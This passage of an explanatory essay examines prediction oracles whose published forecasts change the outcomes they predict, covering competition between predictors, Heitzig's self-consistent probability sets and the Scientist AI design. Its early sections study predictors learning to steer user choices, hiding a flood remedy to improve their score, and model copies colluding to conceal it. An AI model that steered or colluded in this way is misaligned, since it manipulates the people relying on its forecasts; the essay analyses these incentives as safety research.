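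### Does competition work in practice?

So far the evidence comes from small simulations. Hudson trained neural networks to predict which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions, while a simulated user mostly chose the actions that looked best based on the predictions. The training accounted for each prediction's effect on the user's choice, so the networks could have learned to influence that choice.

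Networks trained without competition made the most accurate forecasts of all for the chosen actions. But after an early improvement, their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Networks that competed improved on both measures, and the user did better. In one version, each network competed against a frozen copy of itself. Competition also worked in another version, where random changes inside the network produced two slightly different forecasts.

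Hudson also tested networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced the steering more than removing the reward for it did. Hudson suggests that even a small disagreement gives the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get the neglected action chosen.

The theorems assume that the predictors have the same information. If they don't, a predictor can again gain by hiding a remedy. Suppose one predictor has no information and always forecasts 0.5, so its expected loss is always 0.25. The town averages the forecasts, and reinforcing its levee costs $20 million. If the informed predictor reports honestly, the town reinforces the levee, and the predictor's expected loss is only 0.01 lower than its rival's. If it reports 0.95 for both actions, the town does nothing, and its expected loss is about 0.20 lower. The uninformed predictor can't expose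 the false forecast, so the two need to be about equally well informed. Using two copies of the same model is an obvious way to arrange that.

Copies, however, may collude more easily. If both predictors hide the remedy, each scores zero, the same as if both were honest. Either could gain 0.3025 by revealing the remedy while the other hides it, which normally prevents collusion. But two copies that reason in the same way might both hide it, especially if their training had also given them a goal that favored leaving the levee alone. Hudson's proofs cover predictors whose only goal is a high score, and the experiments didn't test any with other goals.

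## Can a range of probabilities stay true where no single number does?

People who want a conditional forecast have to list the possible responses in advance. Heitzig would keep the simpler question of how likely the event is once the answer is public, and let the oracle reply with a set of probabilities.

In the town with a threshold of 0.3, no single number stays true after publication, but some ranges do. Suppose the town reinforces its levee whenever the highest published probability is at least 0.3. If the oracle publishes "between 0.1 and 0.3", the town does the work and the risk becomes 0.1, which is inside the range. "Between 0.1 and 0.5" would also be true, and so would "between 0 and 1", which is true of every event. If a range only has to contain the true probability, far too many answers qualify.

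### A set that survives every reading

Heitzig's condition is stricter because readers may settle on one part of an answer and ignore the rest. If the town hears "between 0.1 and 0.3" and decides the real figure is 0.1, it does nothing and the risk is 0.8, which is outside the range.

Let *f*(*C*) be the probability of the event after the oracle publishes the set *C*. The set is strongly self-consistent if

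*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

In words, *C* contains every probability that can result when a reader adopts some part of *C* and acts on it, and no others. The parts include the empty set, which stands for no answer.

To find the smallest such set for the town with a threshold of 0.3, start with nothing and add whatever the readings lead to:

1. If the oracle gives no answer, the town leaves its levee alone and the risk is 0.8. The set must therefore contain 0.8.
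2. If the town acts on 0.8, the risk is 0.1, so the set must also contain 0.1.
3. The set {0.1, 0.8} has four parts. The empty part and {0.1} lead to a risk of 0.8, while {0.8} and the whole set lead to 0.1. Nothing new appears, so the process stops.

The oracle can report the two numbers or, more conveniently, the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. The interval is slightly less exact because it includes risks, such as 0.5, that no reading leads to.

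The same steps give {0.1, 0.8} for every threshold up to 0.8. A town that acts on the highest number in the set therefore reinforces its levee whenever its threshold is 0.8 or less, that is, whenever the work is worth doing. The counterfactual oracle led to the same decisions, but its forecast of 0.8 became inaccurate once the town acted. The published set stays accurate because it contains 0.1, the risk after the work.

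For the nervous town, whose threshold is 0.05, the single number 0.1 is already a stable warning. The set {0.1, 0.8} is worse because it has the same effect but is vaguer.

### Why a smallest set always exists

Call a set closed if no reading of it leads to a probability outside it. The full range from 0 to 1 is closed, so at least one closed set exists. Let *M* be the set of probabilities that belong to every closed set. Any part of *M* is also a part of every closed set, so the risk it leads to is in every closed set, and therefore in *M*. This makes *M* closed, and it is the smallest closed set. Each member of *M* must follow from some reading of *M*, because otherwise removing that member would leave a smaller closed set. *M* is therefore strongly self-consistent. It is also not empty, because every closed set contains the risk that follows when there is no answer.

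This is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections. Grunberg and Modigliani needed people's responses to be continuous, but this proof relies only on the fact that a larger set contains everything in a smaller one, so the town's response can jump by any amount.

Heitzig wants the smallest set because it leaves the oracle no choice about what to answer. Someone fixes the rule in advance, and the oracle only estimates what would follow from each possible answer. The rule favours neither high nor low probabilities. If the answer can't affect the event, the set contains only the ordinary single forecast.

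### Too many stable answers, or none

Heitzig writes that the problem with stable single numbers is "not existence but multiplicity". The main example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced, so the oracle helps decide the company's future by choosing one.

In Heitzig's simulation of this example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set then covers roughly 0.10 to 0.26, plus a few isolated values up to 0.40, and leaves out the two optimistic forecasts. A second version of the rule, which must include every stable single number, gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig accepts that choosing between the two versions is a real decision. People would have to make it before using the oracle.

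Preventable disasters have the opposite problem, because a warning that works leaves at most one stable number and sometimes none. Heitzig set out to remove an oracle's choice among several stable numbers, but an oracle that forecasts floods never has that choice. The proposal still helps here because it provides a true answer when no single number is true.

Heitzig's simplest result also excludes warnings that work, because it requires that higher forecasts never lower the probability. The response must be continuous too, and the reaction to a range must never fall outside the reactions to the single numbers in it. Under these conditions, the interval runs from the probability when no answer is given to the stable number that repeated correction would reach.

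For the uncertain council, whose response is 0.8 − 0.7*p*, that formula would give an interval of 0.47 to 0.80. The council could read this as 0.80, which would make the risk 0.24. That is outside the interval, so the interval fails Heitzig's own test. A separate result in the appendix covers falling responses if they are linear and people react to the middle of the range. The interval then has to contain every number in the council's series of corrections, so it runs from 0.24 to 0.80. If the oracle publishes it, the council reacts to the midpoint of 0.52, and the risk is about 0.44, which is within the interval.

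A more general rule for warnings is easy to work out. Suppose higher forecasts never raise the risk, silence leaves it at *a*, no forecast raises it above *a*, and ranges again provoke no extreme reactions. The smallest interval then runs from *r*(*a*) to *a*, where *a* is the counterfactual forecast and *r*(*a*) is the risk if the oracle published that forecast.

The range is therefore widest for the disasters that a warning does most to prevent. In the simplified Covid-19 example, where social distancing always works, the range is 0 to 1, the same range someone who knew nothing about the disease would give.

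### Two numbers without labels

The set {0.1, 0.8} contains the same numbers as the hydrologist's conditional forecast, but doesn't show which action leads to which risk. If the town knows that levee work can only lower the risk, it can infer that 0.8 is the risk of doing nothing.

The set {0.1, 0.8} that saved the other towns can harm a different one. Suppose a town hires its only contractor whenever the forecast flood risk exceeds 0.05. Its risk is 0.1 without the work, but the contractor would damage the levee and raise the risk to 0.8. With no answer from the oracle, the risk stays at 0.1, and if the town acts on a forecast of 0.1, the risk becomes 0.8, so the set is again {0.1, 0.8}. If the oracle publishes this set, the town hires the contractor and will probably flood, even though the set is true. A conditional forecast of 0.1 without the work and 0.8 with it would have shown the town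 that it was safer to leave the levee alone.

A set can also omit a remedy. If the original flood town has a threshold of 0.9, it does nothing in response to a forecast of 0.8, so the process stops at {0.8}. This does no harm if the town set its threshold by comparing costs, because the work would be too expensive. But if the town overestimated the cost or distrusted levees, it would never learn that the work lowers the risk to 0.1.

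### What would a town do with a wide range?

Forecasters normally use a range to express what they don't know. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster with limited data who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at between 50% and 70%. The hydrologist knows everything about the river, yet her range would be 10% to 80%. A town could easily take this range to mean that she has no idea.

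Singh and colleagues point out that a range can leave its readers unable to decide, since one action may be better at some probabilities in it and worse at others. The town with a threshold of 0.5, for example, would do the work at 0.8 but not at 0.1. It needs some further rule, and Singh and colleagues discuss two common ones:

- If the town prepares for the worst case, it goes by 0.8 and reinforces the levee.
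- If it averages the two numbers, it gets 0.45, which is below its threshold. It leaves the levee alone, and the risk stays at 0.8.

Averaging makes the set less useful than the forecasts of the oracle that minimised its Brier loss, because those forecasts did get this town to reinforce its levee. The set contains both 0.1 and 0.8, so it is true whether or not the town acts. An auditor who confirmed that it was true would therefore learn nothing about whether it had prevented a flood.

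Heitzig's startup example assumes a third reaction, in which ambiguity unsettles people. A founder who is told that her chance of success is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 ends up with a chance of about 0.41, almost the same as if the oracle had said nothing. If towns react to wide ranges in the same way, warnings that give such ranges would be about as useful as no warning.

### Why ranges are hard to reward

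In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for sets of probabilities, meaning that no score always makes the true set the uniquely best report. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this result to argue that philosophers can't both judge beliefs by their accuracy and allow beliefs to be sets of probabilities.

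The difficulty appears even when the forecast doesn't influence the event. Suppose developers score single numbers by the Brier loss and want a loss for the range 0.1 to 0.8 that gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. A forecaster who believes the range must do at least as well by reporting it as by reporting 0.1, even if the true risk is 0.1. But a forecaster who is sure of 0.1 must do at least as well by reporting 0.1 as by reporting the range. So at a risk of 0.1, both reports must have the same expected loss, 0.09. By the same reasoning, the range must have an expected loss of 0.16 at a risk of 0.8. Only a loss of 0.18 after a flood and 0.08 after a dry spring meets both conditions.

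A forecaster who is certain that the risk is exactly 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 if she says so, but only 0.13 if she pretends to believe the range. Singh and colleagues prove that the only way to avoid such problems is to give every report the same score, which would not reward honesty.

Calibration doesn't solve this either. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 1" passes this test every time. A range can also fail the test even when it is true. If a hundred towns hear "between 0.1 and 0.8" and all reinforce their levees, about 10 floods are likely. The forecaster passes if there are 10 to 80 floods, but there is a 45% chance of fewer than 10.

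In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues recover a set of probabilities from the single forecasts its holder finds acceptable under an ordinary proper score. For someone whose set is {0.1, 0.8}, the result depends on what makes a forecast acceptable. If it must be the best report for at least one probability in the set, she names 0.1 and 0.8. If it is enough that no other forecast does better for every probability in the set, she names every number from 0.1 to 0.8. If it must minimize her worst expected Brier loss, she names only 0.5.

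Singh and colleagues instead give the forecaster a share of the reader's results. After the forecaster reports, the reader randomly picks a rule for combining the probabilities, having told her beforehand only how likely each rule is. This can make the true set the best report. But it gives an oracle a stake in what happens to the town. The proof also assumes that the reader's decision doesn't change the probabilities, and levee work does change them.

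Heitzig scores a model's prediction instead of the set. The model predicts a single probability for each answer the oracle might give, and a separate search uses these predictions to find the smallest set. Once the oracle publishes that set, developers can score the model's prediction for it with an ordinary proper scoring rule.

Developers still have to be careful how they use those scores. In the earlier example, intensive care patients have a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it, and they get the care only if the forecast is over 70%. An accurate model leads the search to {0.2, 0.9}. If doctors go by the higher number, they give the care, and the model's prediction of 0.2 has an expected logarithmic loss of about 0.50. Suppose another model falsely predicts 0.7 after every answer. The search then stops at {0.7}, doctors withhold the care, and the expected loss is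 only about 0.44. Developers who kept the model with the lower loss would keep the inaccurate one. Heitzig therefore requires that training send no signal back through the choice of set. Consequence-invariant training would also rule out this kind of selection.

Even then, nobody checks the 0.8 if the town always reinforces its levee. Heitzig leaves open how a model should learn about answers it never gives.

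### What the Scientist AI design leaves to people

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say the design aims to separate understanding from any preference about how the world turns out. Bengio and colleagues address the objection that publishing a prediction may change the outcome and make the prediction wrong by treating publication as an intervention. The predictor estimates the probability of a flood if someone sets the published number to *q*, an intervention they write as do(*Q̃* = *q*).

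This differs from treating the number as evidence. If the predictor learned that the system had published 0.8, it might infer that the snow was deep. It could infer nothing about the snow from a number someone set to 0.8 by hand, because setting the number changes only what happens afterwards. To teach the difference, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, deliberate cases of self-influencing predictions to the training data.

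The predictor can give a definite answer for every *q* without contradiction, because the answer doesn't have to equal *q*. Bengio and colleagues conclude that self-influence calls for care when the scaffold chooses what to publish, but doesn't by itself give the predictor a hidden goal.

Heitzig offers the smallest set as a rule for the scaffold, but notes that the existing design publishes only one output. A range could also help the guardrail that checks for harm. Instead of comparing one estimate with a limit, it could use the upper end of a range and choose between releasing the answer, withholding it and deferring the decision.

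People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Bengio and colleagues call the definition of harm a very difficult normative question and don't try to settle it. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option. That assumption fails for the flood, where silence is dangerous, and they note that such cases need separate treatment.
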